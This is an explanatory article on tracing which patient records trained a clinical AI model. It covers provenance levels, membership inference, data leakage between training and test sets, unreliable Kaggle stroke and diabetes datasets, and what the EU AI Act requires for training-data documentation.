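# Sample-level provenance in clinical machine learning: tracing which patient records shaped a deployed model

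## What it means to trace a patient record into a model

Sample-level provenance documents which individual patient records a developer used to train a medical AI model, when, and in what role. Hospitals and regulators want it so they can find out why a model makes mistakes, check a developer's claims about its data, and respond to patients who ask whether a model learned from their scans or who want those scans removed. They usually get only a description of the training data as a whole.

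Developers train a clinical machine-learning model on thousands of past cases labelled with the right answers. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) until its answers are close to the right ones. The cases come from ordinary care, so an X-ray that a hospital took to look for pneumonia in one person may be used years later to train software to look for it in others. Lawyers call this secondary use, meaning the use of health data for something other than the care that produced it.

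Four parties have a stake in the link between record and model. The patient is the person the record describes. The hospital holds the records and knows whose they are, but seldom hears what became of those it handed over. The developer, which hospitals that buy from it call the vendor, builds the model and usually has no patient names. The regulator decides whether the product may go on the market and can demand its technical documentation. Patients tend to know least. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that training typically relies on broad consent or a waiver, and that patients rarely learn which model used their data. That model may well be used on them later. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses an AI trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens.

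### One X-ray on its way into a model

The developer of a hypothetical pneumonia detector trains it for 30 epochs (full passes through the training examples) on 120,000 chest X-rays from 60,000 patients at three hospitals, an average of two X-rays per patient. Over the full training run, the model processes 3.6 million X-rays, counting repeats. After each epoch, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters at that point.

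One of the 60,000 is a woman, also invented, who came to an emergency department with a cough. The hospital took two images, one from the front and one from the side, and a radiologist wrote a single report on both. "Her record" could mean several things. The hospital record is everything the hospital holds about her, including images, the report, notes, blood results and billing codes. A training example, or sample, is one item the model is trained on, here one shrunken image labeled yes or no for pneumonia. She is one patient with two training examples, which are shown to the model 60 times in total over 30 epochs.

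Real collections are messier. MIMIC-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies (examinations with their reports) of 65,379 patients. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how the set was made in enough detail to show what the early steps keep and lose.

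Extraction comes first. The Boston team searched the hospital's system for emergency-department chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016, kept only the list of patients, and then pulled every chest X-ray and report from those years for everyone on the list. An image taken in another ward for an unrelated reason could therefore be included because the emergency department had X-rayed the same patient. Papers normally give the search criteria, dates and totals, but not why a particular image was included or, if a radiologist later corrected its report, what the report said when it was copied.

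The next step is de-identification, the removal or alteration of identifying details. Johnson and colleagues gave every patient, study and image a new random identifier, shifted each patient's dates into the future by a fixed amount, and covered names and dates in the images with black boxes. The date shift preserves the order of a patient's visits but not the season or weekday. A published file links each image to its new study and patient numbers but, by design, not to the original record. If the woman with the cough had been in this collection, she would be identified only by an eight-digit number, and tracing that number back to her would depend on whether the hospital kept a key.

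The image then needs a label. Rereading 120,000 X-rays is expensive, so software often reads the old reports instead. For MIMIC-CXR, it marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. Someone still has to convert those marks to yes or no. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, which used a similar public collection called CheXpert, Askari and Golnari (2026) ignored the uncertain labels and counted blanks as negative. Under that rule, "no pneumonia" on the woman's X-ray may mean that the radiologist ruled it out or that the report never mentioned it, and the documentation records the rule but not which of the two happened.

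Such labels can be badly wrong. Three radiologists reread 100 randomly chosen X-rays for Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, and by majority vote found 20 wrong labels, 16 of them on images with pneumonia and a label of "no pneumonia". (The images came from a sample with extra pneumonia cases, so the rate may not hold for the whole collection.)

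Cleaning removes unusable or contradictory images, and typically the only record of what was removed is a count. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports the removal of 22 images labelled with both "no finding" and a finding, but the count doesn't identify them. The same paper gives the number of MIMIC-CXR patients as 64,588, which is 791 fewer than Johnson and colleagues give, and the totals alone can't show which patients account for the difference. Cleaning also changes row positions. Once a filter drops an earlier row, row 500 of the output is no longer row 500 of the input. To keep track of these changes, Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, built an index that stores, for each step, which input rows every output row came from.

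The split assigns each example to training, which adjusts the parameters, validation, which helps the developer choose between versions, or testing, which measures the final result. In the invented detector, all 120,000 X-rays are training examples, and the developer keeps other patients aside for validation and testing. Papers routinely report the size of each split but often omit which images went into it. The smartphone paper, for example, reports 248,263 MIMIC-CXR images for training and 1,759 for testing, divided at random. The assignment of each image matters because a random split by image rather than by patient could put the woman's front view in the training set and her side view in the test set. The model would then get credit for recognising someone it had already seen.

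Training then runs for 30 epochs. In each one, the program shuffles the examples, takes them in small batches and adjusts the parameters after every batch. Tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases keep the settings and the versions of the dataset and model, but according to *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026), they are a poor fit for details such as preprocessing steps. There is usually no record of which batch held the woman's front view in epoch 17. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) write in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* that in practice no reliable record exists of when a sample entered training or which updates it influenced.

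A patient's record can also shape a model indirectly, because many developers start from a model that somebody else has already trained. RAD-DINO, one such starting point for chest X-rays, was trained partly on CheXpert, as Askari and Golnari note. A developer who starts from it could leave a CheXpert patient out of their own training data and still build on that patient's images.

When training ends, the invented developer has 30 checkpoints and releases the one that does best on the validation set. If that is the checkpoint from epoch 24, the last six showings of every X-ray did not affect the released model. The developer gives the release a version number and documentation. The other 29 checkpoints take up disk space, but deleting them destroys the evidence of how the model developed. A year later the developer updates the detector with newer X-rays, starting from the old parameters.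 The new version descends from the woman's images even if the new training list omits them, so anyone who reads only the latest release notes will not learn that her images were used.

### Provenance of a dataset and of a sample

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the usual definition of provenance in *PROV-Overview* (2013). It is information on the "entities, activities, and people involved" in making data or another thing, which others can use to judge its quality and trustworthiness. For the woman's front view, the entities are the archive file, its de-identified copy and the shrunken image. The activities are the program runs that turned each into the next, and the people are the engineers who ran them. *Approaches and Criteria for Provenance in Biomedical Data Sets and Workflows* (Gierend, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) defines provenance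 more briefly as "what happened" to the data.

Neither definition specifies how detailed the provenance record must be. Dataset-level provenance documents where a whole dataset came from and how its makers prepared it. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of this kind for cancer care. It covers sources, the total number of individuals, inclusion and exclusion criteria, the collection period and details of de-identification, all of which describe the collection as a whole. Large companies' lineage systems, which track how data moves between their computers, are designed to stop at the same level. According to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026), Meta's system records which process produced which table,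 and anything below the dataset is out of scope.

Sample-level provenance follows each training example from its hospital record into specific training runs. Suppose the invented developer has filled in a dataset-level form perfectly, and the woman asks whether the detector learned from her X-ray. The form shows that her hospital contributed emergency-department images from the year of her visit, so the answer is "probably". A more certain answer requires an audit trail, with linked entries that lead from the model back to single hospital records and from each record forward to every model that used it. Such trails are scarce, and *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) notes that developers rarely connect provenance end to end with the training and evaluation of language models. Adding tracking later is also hard. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a system that tracks single records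 in AI training data, but its users cannot add that tracking to an existing dataset.

Tracing, which covers what happened to the data, is also different from explaining why the model gave a particular answer. Chen and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and Mathes and colleagues list provenance and explainability as separate principles. If the hypothetical detector misses a pneumonia, a trace can produce every training X-ray from the same scanner, but it cannot show that the model was responding to a chest tube instead of the lung.

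Vonderhaar and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that saving enough provenance makes a model interpretable, and they demonstrate this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Using the saved data and preprocessing steps, they recomputed the same line in Excel. This works because a person can follow a fitted line by hand. For a more complex model, their provenance file has to include the output of a separate explanation method, so the explanation comes from that method.

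### Used, influential, detectable

The claim that a patient record "shaped" a model can mean that the model was trained on the record, that the record changed how the model behaves, or that someone can still detect the record in the model or recover it.

Whether a record was used is a matter of bookkeeping, but records can be used in different ways. A validation X-ray is not used to update the model's parameters, but it may have influenced the choice of epoch 24 over epoch 25. A log of which records were used is therefore nearly useless unless it also gives each record's role, such as training or validation.

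One way to find out whether a record changed a model's behaviour is to train the model with the record and again without it, then compare the answers. Nobody does that for each of 120,000 X-rays, so researchers train models on random subsets or compute influence scores, which estimate how much one example changed the model's behaviour on another case. Tang and colleagues scored 2,000 chest X-rays by their contribution to a pneumonia classifier's accuracy. Of these, 41.5% had negative scores, and removing the lowest-scoring images improved the classifier, while removing images at random had little effect. The study was small and used a simple classifier, but given its results, removing the woman's X-ray from the invented detector's training data would quite likely leave the detector's overall accuracy unchanged.

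Overall accuracy can hide how much a patient's records affect a model's predictions for that patient. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and for every patient compared the 100 models that had seen that person's earlier records with the 100 that had not. On the patient's later records, which no model had trained on, predictions shifted little on average, but some moved by more than 70 percentage points. The effect also depended heavily on the type of model. On emergency-department health records, inclusion significantly changed the predictions for 93.53% of the training records when the model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and for 0.77% when it was logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs).

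Detection means inferring whether a given record was in a model's training data without access to the training logs. The standard tool is membership inference, which guesses this from the model's behaviour. Askari and Golnari applied it to chest X-ray classifiers that shared a fixed image encoder, RAD-DINO, but differed in the small final part on top. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The simplest final part scored 0.694, and a larger one scored 0.694 after five epochs of training and 0.907 after 30. All of them were about equally good at reading X-rays. Detectability can therefore differ even between models trained on the same patients. These figures are for CheXpert, a public collection that the encoder had also been trained on, so the researchers treat them as an upper bound. On a second public collection the gap was smaller, with 0.692 for the simplest part and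 0.810 for the larger one after 30 epochs.

Training on a record can also go undetected. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model of electronic health records and found no clear separation between patients inside and outside its training set. Recovering a record's content is harder than detecting its use, but it may still be possible after the source is deleted. In the *OriginBlame* experiments, provenance correctly identified the content that a model had memorised, and the researchers tried to make the model forget it. They could still extract the content because the model had also learned it from outside those individual records.

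For the invented detector, a record can be used without affecting other patients' diagnoses or being detectable by a test. The woman's front view shows a clear chest like thousands of others, so it may go through training 30 times without doing either. An X-ray with a rare set of findings may well change another patient's diagnosis and leave a detectable trace, since atypical patients were the easiest to detect in Askari and Golnari's data. A test would probably miss a validation patient, even though that patient's record was used to choose the released version. A test can also be positive by chance for someone who has never been to any of the three hospitals.

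Which question matters depends on who is asking. Suppose the woman comes back in five years, this time with a real pneumonia. Knolle and colleagues found that models caught fewer cases when patients returned with a condition absent from their own records in the training data, and that the predictions leaned towards the earlier, healthier state. A hospital that wanted a radiologist to read her new X-ray without the detector would need to know whether the detector was trained on her old ones. De-identification protects her privacy but makes this hard to find out.

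## Choosing between tracing whole datasets and tracing single records

A hospital that wants to know whether a detector was trained on one woman's old X-rays needs provenance records for individual patients. Most questions about a model's data need less detail. The simplest option is a good description of the whole dataset. Batch-level tracing is one step finer. For each group of records, the developer notes which hospital exported it, when, from which scanners, and which version of the labelling software processed the reports. Each finer level takes more work to maintain and holds more information about identifiable people, so anyone who argues for tracing single records has to show that the coarser levels fail. The arguments from accountability, audit and patients' rights are not equally good.

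### Accountability

The accountability argument starts from cases where a model causes harm, for example by missing a pneumonia. The cause may lie in particular training records, such as X-rays with the wrong label, and someone has to find those records to correct the fault and decide who is responsible for it. The model's parameters don't identify them, because the parameters are the sum of many small adjustments and contain no list of what caused each one. A developer that sells a model for use on patients should therefore keep the information needed to trace its errors back to those records.

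The obvious objection to tracing single records is that medicine mostly works without that level of detail. Regulators approve drugs because trials show that they work, sometimes before anyone fully understands why, and hospitals judge a device by how often it fails. When a fault comes from the factory, the maker traces the batch and recalls it. Similarly, a hospital whose pneumonia detector misses cases should stop using it. If faulty labelling software caused the misses, the developer should drop every X-ray the software processed and retrain, which requires only batch records.

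Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one favourable test, even at an outside hospital, cannot establish that a model works where somebody wants to use it. Patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. A hospital that can't rely on someone else's results therefore has reason to ask whose data the model learned from. But a breakdown by hospital, period and equipment would answer that question, so this argument supports tracing batches of records, not single ones.

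The reason to trace single records is that batches have to be chosen in advance. Tablets from one batch share a fault because they came from the same mixture, but patients from one hospital in one month may share very little. Suppose the invented pneumonia detector fails on people with chest tubes. The developer grouped its records by hospital and export date, so people with chest tubes are scattered through all the groups. With a trail to each hospital record, investigators can look up who had a tube and form the right group once they know the fault. Some harms also concern only one person. Knolle and colleagues found that a patient's own earlier records can pull a model's later predictions towards that earlier state, and no batch would single out those records.

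The accountability argument is weak in its first premise, because many faults come from missing records. If a detector never trained on X-rays showing chest tubes, no particular X-ray caused the resulting mistakes, but a table of counts would show the gap. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep the link between a model and its training records, so that someone can follow it when investigating a fault requires it, but a poor reason to inspect every record of every model.

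### Audit

Auditing is a narrower and stronger reason to trace single records. Some claims developers make about their training data are false if even one record contradicts them, such as that no test patient appeared in training, that nobody in the training set opted out, or that the 120,000 X-rays come from 60,000 different people. Dataset-level documentation can't verify these claims, because the totals can look the same whether or not they are true. To check them, an auditor needs a list of the individual records.

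The usual objection to tracing single records is cost. Developers have to assign identifiers, carry them through every cleaning step and keep the lists for years, and a small developer might reasonably prefer to spend the money on better labels. Auditors in other fields manage by checking a sample.

Sampling works when problems are common. An auditor who checks 300 of the 120,000 X-rays has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record if 1% of them are bad. If the only bad records are 12 X-rays from people who had opted out, the chance falls to 3%. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from, and that list is most of what record-level tracing requires. For the invented detector, it would be a manifest, which is a fixed list of the training examples behind one model version, with an identifier and a hash for each. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it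 changes if the contents change. A manifest of 120,000 rows fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. Logging every training step is a separate task, and none of the claims above depends on it.

### The same patient in training and test sets

Patient overlap is the clearest example of something an auditor can only check with the full list of records. A test set is meant to show how a model performs on new patients. Suppose a developer has 120,000 chest X-rays, exactly two per patient, and puts a random 10% of the images in the test set without checking which patients they belong to. For any one of the 12,000 test images, there is a 90% chance that the same patient's other image is in the training set. About 10,800 test images therefore come from patients whose X-rays the model has already trained on. In general, if each patient has k images and the test set takes a fraction f of all images, the chance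 that a test image has at least one image from the same patient in the training set is 1 − f^(k−1). With five images per patient and the same 10% test set, the chance is 99.99%.

Overlap matters because chests are recognisable. The same rib shape, old scar or pacemaker appears in a patient's training and test images, and the two often carry the same label because one radiology report covers both. The model can get the test image right by matching it to the training image, without detecting pneumonia. If 90% of test images come from patients in the training set, and the model is right for 95% of those images and 80% of the others, the developer will measure and publish an accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. The hospital that installs the model will get 80%, because its patients are new.

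Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on brain scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. An MRI scan is three-dimensional, and researchers often cut it into flat slices to get more training examples. The team trained three image-recognition networks to detect Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. They compared keeping each person's slices together with dividing the slices at random, which allowed slices of one brain to appear in both the training and test sets. The random division raised average test accuracy by 30% and 29% on two public Alzheimer's collections, by 48% on a public Parkinson's collection and by 55% on a local one. They then repeated the comparison with random labels, so there was nothing about disease to learn. Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, when each person's slices stayed together, but about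 96% when the slices were divided at random. The networks can only have reached 96% by recognising individual brains.

That is a severe case. Neighbouring slices of one brain are far more alike than a front and a side view of one chest, and the study found the problem worst in small datasets, so a large X-ray collection would probably show a smaller gap. The developer can only find out how much smaller by splitting the data properly.

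Published documentation seldom reveals overlap, since the training and test sets can be the same sizes with or without it. Comparing file contents finds exact copies, but misses two views of one chest or two X-rays of the same patient taken a year apart. Matching records may also come from different patients. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* uses a heart-disease table of 303 rows, two of which match in every column. The table has no patient identifiers, so the two rows could be one person recorded twice or two people with the same values. Rerunning the analysis without one of the rows hardly changed the results, but did not show which was the case.

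An auditor can check whether any patient is in both the training set and the test set by comparing the pseudonyms in each. A pseudonym is a code that replaces a patient's identity and that only the holder of a key can reverse. The check works only if each patient keeps the same code throughout. If the hospital issues a new code at every visit, or a patient has had X-rays at two of the three hospitals, the same patient can be in both sets under different codes.

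Copied datasets make it harder to keep training and test patients separate. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) found duplicates and missing metadata among medical-imaging datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload data. A developer who combines two copies may unknowingly put the same patients in both the training and test sets. Separate studies can share patients too. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review of 51 early studies, could not establish how far their datasets overlapped. Some hospitals had supplied data to several studies, and other studies used open repositories, often without giving a version or date. A test on supposedly outside data may therefore include patients the model was trained on.

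Reviewers now look for this problem. According to *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, the PROBAST+AI checklist for judging prediction studies covers data leakage, in which test information reaches the training process. But a reviewer with just the published article can check only whether it reports splitting the data by patient.

### Patient rights

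The patient rights argument begins with the law, which in many places lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them, object to how it uses that data, or ask it to delete that data. How far this extends to training data varies. These rights are worth little if nobody can locate the data. The hospital has the woman's name and the developer has her images, and neither can answer her without a link between the two.

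The strongest objection to tracing single records is that it creates a new store of sensitive data. Being on the list for a pneumonia detector reveals little more than that the patient had a chest X-ray, but being on the list of positive cases for an HIV or psychosis model reveals a diagnosis. Hospitals de-identify records to break the link between patient and record, and if they keep a key, anyone who steals it together with the data can re-identify all 60,000 patients. Most of these patients would bear that risk for the benefit of the few who ask about the model.

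Splitting the provenance trail between the hospital and the developer reduces the privacy risk. The hospital keeps the key that links patients to pseudonyms, and the developer keeps a list of the pseudonyms whose records it used. When a patient asks whether her record was used, the hospital sends the developer only her pseudonym, and the developer answers yes or no. The hospital already holds her full notes, so keeping the key there adds little to what a thief could take. The developer's list contains no names, though someone could still identify a patient from an unusual image. Even if the trail were deleted, someone could still detect that her record was used, because membership inference doesn't need a log.

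This doesn't help with public collections like MIMIC-CXR, whose makers published no link to the original records and whose users are spread around the world. A developer who trains on such a collection can't find a named patient in it and has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Alternatively, and with less effort, the hospital can tell everyone it X-rayed in certain years that it plans to share the images, and let people opt out before the export. This works for patients who object at the start, but not for someone who changes her mind after training or wants to know whether the model about to read her X-ray was trained on her earlier images. Patients' rights are the strongest argument for tracing single records, because the question is about one person and a description of a group can't answer it with certainty. But this argument calls for a list of patients and images, not a record of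 the epochs in which each image was used.

### Two Kaggle tables and 125 prediction models

The failures that these arguments describe are subtle. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a much cruder one in two Kaggle datasets, one for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes. The paper assessed both against the nine data provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what authors should report about a clinical prediction model. Both scored zero because they came with no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

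The contents also looked wrong, according to *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Khusainov, 2026), a report for a Russian medical news site. In the stroke table, which has 5,110 rows, the pattern of glucose values changes abruptly after a certain group of patient numbers, ages stop at 82, and only 0.3% of values are missing, nearly all in one column. Real hospital tables have gaps, because doctors don't order every test for every patient. The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows, of which 6,939 are complete duplicates, and almost 30,000 of its supposed patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28. It also doesn't separate type 1 from type 2 diabetes. Gibson and colleagues conclude that researchers and clinicians should not rely on the tables because nobody can verify them. They do not claim to have proved that anyone made the data up.

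A search for articles that used the tables found 653 items, which the team narrowed to 125 peer-reviewed studies from 32 countries. Of these, 103 used the stroke table, 20 used the diabetes table and one used both. The remaining article, also on stroke, had already been retracted. Together the articles reported about 7% of the provenance details recommended in TRIPOD+AI.

The stroke table's uploader had given a warning, and a copy on another repository, titled *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, still lists the source as confidential and limits use to education. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, some authors nevertheless named a source, variously crediting clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and electronic records from the consultancy McKinsey. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination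 logistic prediction models* uses a Kaggle stroke table to illustrate a statistical method and calls it a "retrospective cohort", which implies that someone followed real patients. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* sets a better example by stating that its authors cannot confirm whether their public dataset describes real people and by treating the data only as a benchmark.

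*AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, in The Medical Republic, reports that among the 125 articles, 67% of those on stroke and 80% of those on diabetes made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three models, and a medical device patent cites one model. Another 11 had become computer or phone tools, and two of those, both stroke calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic article appeared. The evidence of clinical use looks thin. Retraction Watch mentions a plan to use one model at an Indonesian hospital, a claim of a successful stroke diagnosis with another, and a third that was being deployed in a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed.

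The articles also appear in 86 reviews. Adrian Barnett, who co-wrote the study, told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, mixes ten articles that used Kaggle data with three that used electronic health records.

Journals have moved slowly. By May, Scientific Reports had retracted three of the articles because their authors couldn't account for the data, and was investigating three more. Elsevier and MDPI, which had published nine and 11 of them, said they were looking into it. One author defended his article by listing 25 others that used the same table, but the journal retracted it anyway. By 10 July, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral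 student.

Kaggle did less. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on its users to describe where data come from, that the two tables break none of its rules, and that synthetic data are legitimate there but unsuitable as primary evidence for medical decisions. That July, Kaggle did remove a different dataset, a collection of face photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients but included film stars. Barnett had failed months earlier to persuade Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless. Kaggle removed it because of a copyright complaint, as described in Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

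Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, reports a similar proposal, made after another Kaggle dataset, of children's faces labelled for autism, was used in more than 90 papers. Under that proposal, journals would refuse work that uses datasets outside a register of validated ones. This would have stopped the stroke and diabetes articles, but it would also exclude new data until someone had validated it.

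A record-level log alone would not have stopped the teams. The stroke table has an identifier column, so a perfect log could have listed all 5,110 identifiers, a hash of each row, its role in training or testing and every epoch that used it. Each row would still have led back only to the same upload by the same user. An attempt to trace the records to a hospital would have failed at the first step, but anyone could have found the same gap by asking which hospital the table came from. The missing information concerned the whole dataset, and every author, reviewer and editor who looked could see that it was missing.

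### Which level answers which question

Dataset-level documentation can answer some important questions. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 70 had used public benchmark datasets, and 60 of those had used the same 400 cases or a direct copy. All 70 detected existing kidney disease rather than predicting it in advance. Knowing which dataset each study used was enough to establish this. The table below gives the coarsest level of tracing that can answer each question, assuming the documentation is accurate.

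| Question | Coarsest level that answers it | What someone has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Do the records describe real patients, and who collected them? | Whole dataset | A named source that others can contact, with dates, purpose and method |
| Can the data support prediction, or only recognition of existing disease? | Whole dataset | The timing of measurements relative to diagnoses |
| Did the model train on patients like ours? | Batch | Counts by hospital, period, scanner, age and sex |
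| Did X-rays from a faulty scanner go into it? | Batch | Scanner and export date for each group |
| Does any test patient also appear in the training set? | Patient | One consistent pseudonym per person, and the split each image went to |
| Did the developer leave out everyone who opted out? | Patient | The pseudonym list, plus the hospital's key and opt-out list |
| Did the model train on this woman's X-rays? | Patient | The pseudonym list and the hospital's key |
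| Did the model train on this image with this wrong label? | Training example | A manifest with a hash of the image and its label |
| Which released versions, including later updates, descend from this image? | Training example, linked to training runs | A manifest for each version, and a note of which version each update started from |
| Why did the model give this answer? | None | Tracing can't answer this without a separate method of explanation |

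## Establishing what medical-device regulators require

A list of patients and images answers questions that no description of a dataset can, but a developer who has to pay for one will first ask whether the law demands it. Some guides to the law imply that it does. In fact, the medical-device rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom contain no express duty to list the individual records behind a model. They call mainly for a description of each dataset, and the EU's detailed provisions on training data won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Still, a few duties would be very hard to carry out without a list of records. (Privacy law, which gives patients their own claims on the data, is a separate matter.)

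### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most medical AI falls into that class, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, because an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside check before sale. Notified bodies, which governments authorise to certify products, carry out these checks. Makers can certify some of the lowest-risk devices themselves, so these may not count as high-risk. The invented pneumonia detector helps doctors diagnose a serious illness, so it would almost certainly need a notified body's check.

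Article 10 covers data. The European Commission's *Article 10* entry, in its online guide to the Act, gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Developers must have data management practices that cover "the origin of data" and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The practices must also cover labelling, cleaning, possible biases and known gaps. The developer of the invented detector could cover origin and purpose in two sentences, stating that three named hospitals supplied the X-rays and took them between certain dates to diagnose and treat patients. If one hospital had taken some of its images for a screening study, the developer would need batch records to separate those images from the ones taken for patient care.

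Article 10 also requires data that are, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This does not necessarily mean checking every label, because the duty is to make an effort and the developer can meet the article's quality standards across a combination of datasets. But if a developer reread a sample and found one label in five wrong, as Tang and colleagues did, it would struggle to defend leaving the labels alone. Running better labelling software over the whole collection might be enough to fix them.

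According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* entry, the technical documentation must include datasheets with a "general description" of the training datasets and information about their "provenance, scope and main characteristics". The law's use of "provenance" may explain some of the confusion, but the word refers to datasets rather than to individual records. The annex also calls for a description of the labelling and cleaning methods. A developer could meet that requirement by truthfully stating that it removed images with contradictory labels, even if it couldn't identify any of those images.

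Other parts of the annex help to trace a model back to earlier ones. Developers must describe any pre-trained system they built on, including RAD-DINO if a detector started from it. They must also explain how each version relates to earlier ones and describe relevant changes over the product's life. A reader of the file for the detector's second version could see that it was developed from the first, though the file need not mention the woman with the cough or her two images.

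The phrase "versioning and traceability across the data lifecycle" describes good practice but does not appear in Annex IV, although VDE, a German engineering association, lists it among the annex's requirements. aai-institute's *Data documentation*, a guide for engineers, keeps closer to the law and links the same point of the annex to datasheets.

Developers also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company works. The European Commission's *Article 17* entry requires these to cover how the developer acquires, labels, filters, stores and retains data. The article sets no retention period, so a developer could adopt a procedure for keeping the training images for ten years or for deleting them after release, though a notified body might well question the second. The effort can be proportionate to the company's size, and a device maker can add these procedures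 to the quality system it already has under device law.

### Logs of use and logs of training

Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that someone can trace how they function. The logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring the product after sale and in operation. This is the provision people are most likely to mistake for a duty to log training.

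For the invented detector, such a log might show that version 1.2 processed an X-ray one morning and gave it a pneumonia score of 0.12. It would not record which images were used to train the model in epoch 17. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result, all of which describe the system in use. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) also describes the logs as a record of events during operation.

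In its guide, aai-institute reads the article more broadly and lists tracing back to the training data among the practices that support it. There is a case for this, because the article covers situations in which a system may become dangerous, and someone investigating one may need to know what data the model was trained on. But the duty concerns what the system itself can record, and aai-institute acknowledges that the Act doesn't specify which data to log. I expect a regulator would have trouble enforcing the broader reading.

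If every entry in the operating log includes the model's version number, an investigator can still trace a missed pneumonia to the version that missed it, and then to that version's manifest if the developer kept one. Article 19 requires these logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for a disease that doctors may recognise only years later.

### Access to data that nobody has to keep

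According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, developers must keep a system's technical documentation, quality-system documents, notified-body decisions and declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This list does not include the training, validation and test datasets.

The European Commission's *Article 74* entry nevertheless gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, "full access" to those datasets as far as their tasks require. For medical AI, this is normally the authority that already supervises devices. The authority can get source code only after it has exhausted checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Notified bodies have a similar right to the datasets during certification. If they find that the training data fall short, the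 developer has to retrain before applying again.

These two articles leave a gap. Suppose the detector goes on sale in September 2028 and an authority starts investigating missed pneumonias in 2035. The developer must still have its datasheets, but the authority's right to the X-rays is of little use if the developer deleted them in 2029 under its own retention procedure. Privacy is a better reason to delete them than storage cost. The X-rays are health data about 60,000 people, while 120,000 images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, at one byte per pixel, take up about 6 gigabytes.

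An authority with the full saved dataset of 120,000 images could look for duplicates and reread labels, but it would need consistent pseudonyms to check for patient overlap and the hospital's key to find a particular woman. Article 74 does not oblige the developer to provide either.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act's duties on training data do not yet bind medical-device makers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

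Article 74 is in a different chapter, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But its right of access covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a medical device as high-risk don't apply until 2028. An authority could hardly use that right on the detector before then.

After August 2028, many detectors may stay outside the new duties. Under the Omnibus, if at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the developer can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the provision the same way in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A detector first sold in June 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without an Annex IV datasheet, while a rival released that September would need one. It is unclear whether retraining the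 older detector on newer X-rays, with nothing else changed, would count as a significant design change.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline could apply to older detectors in public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

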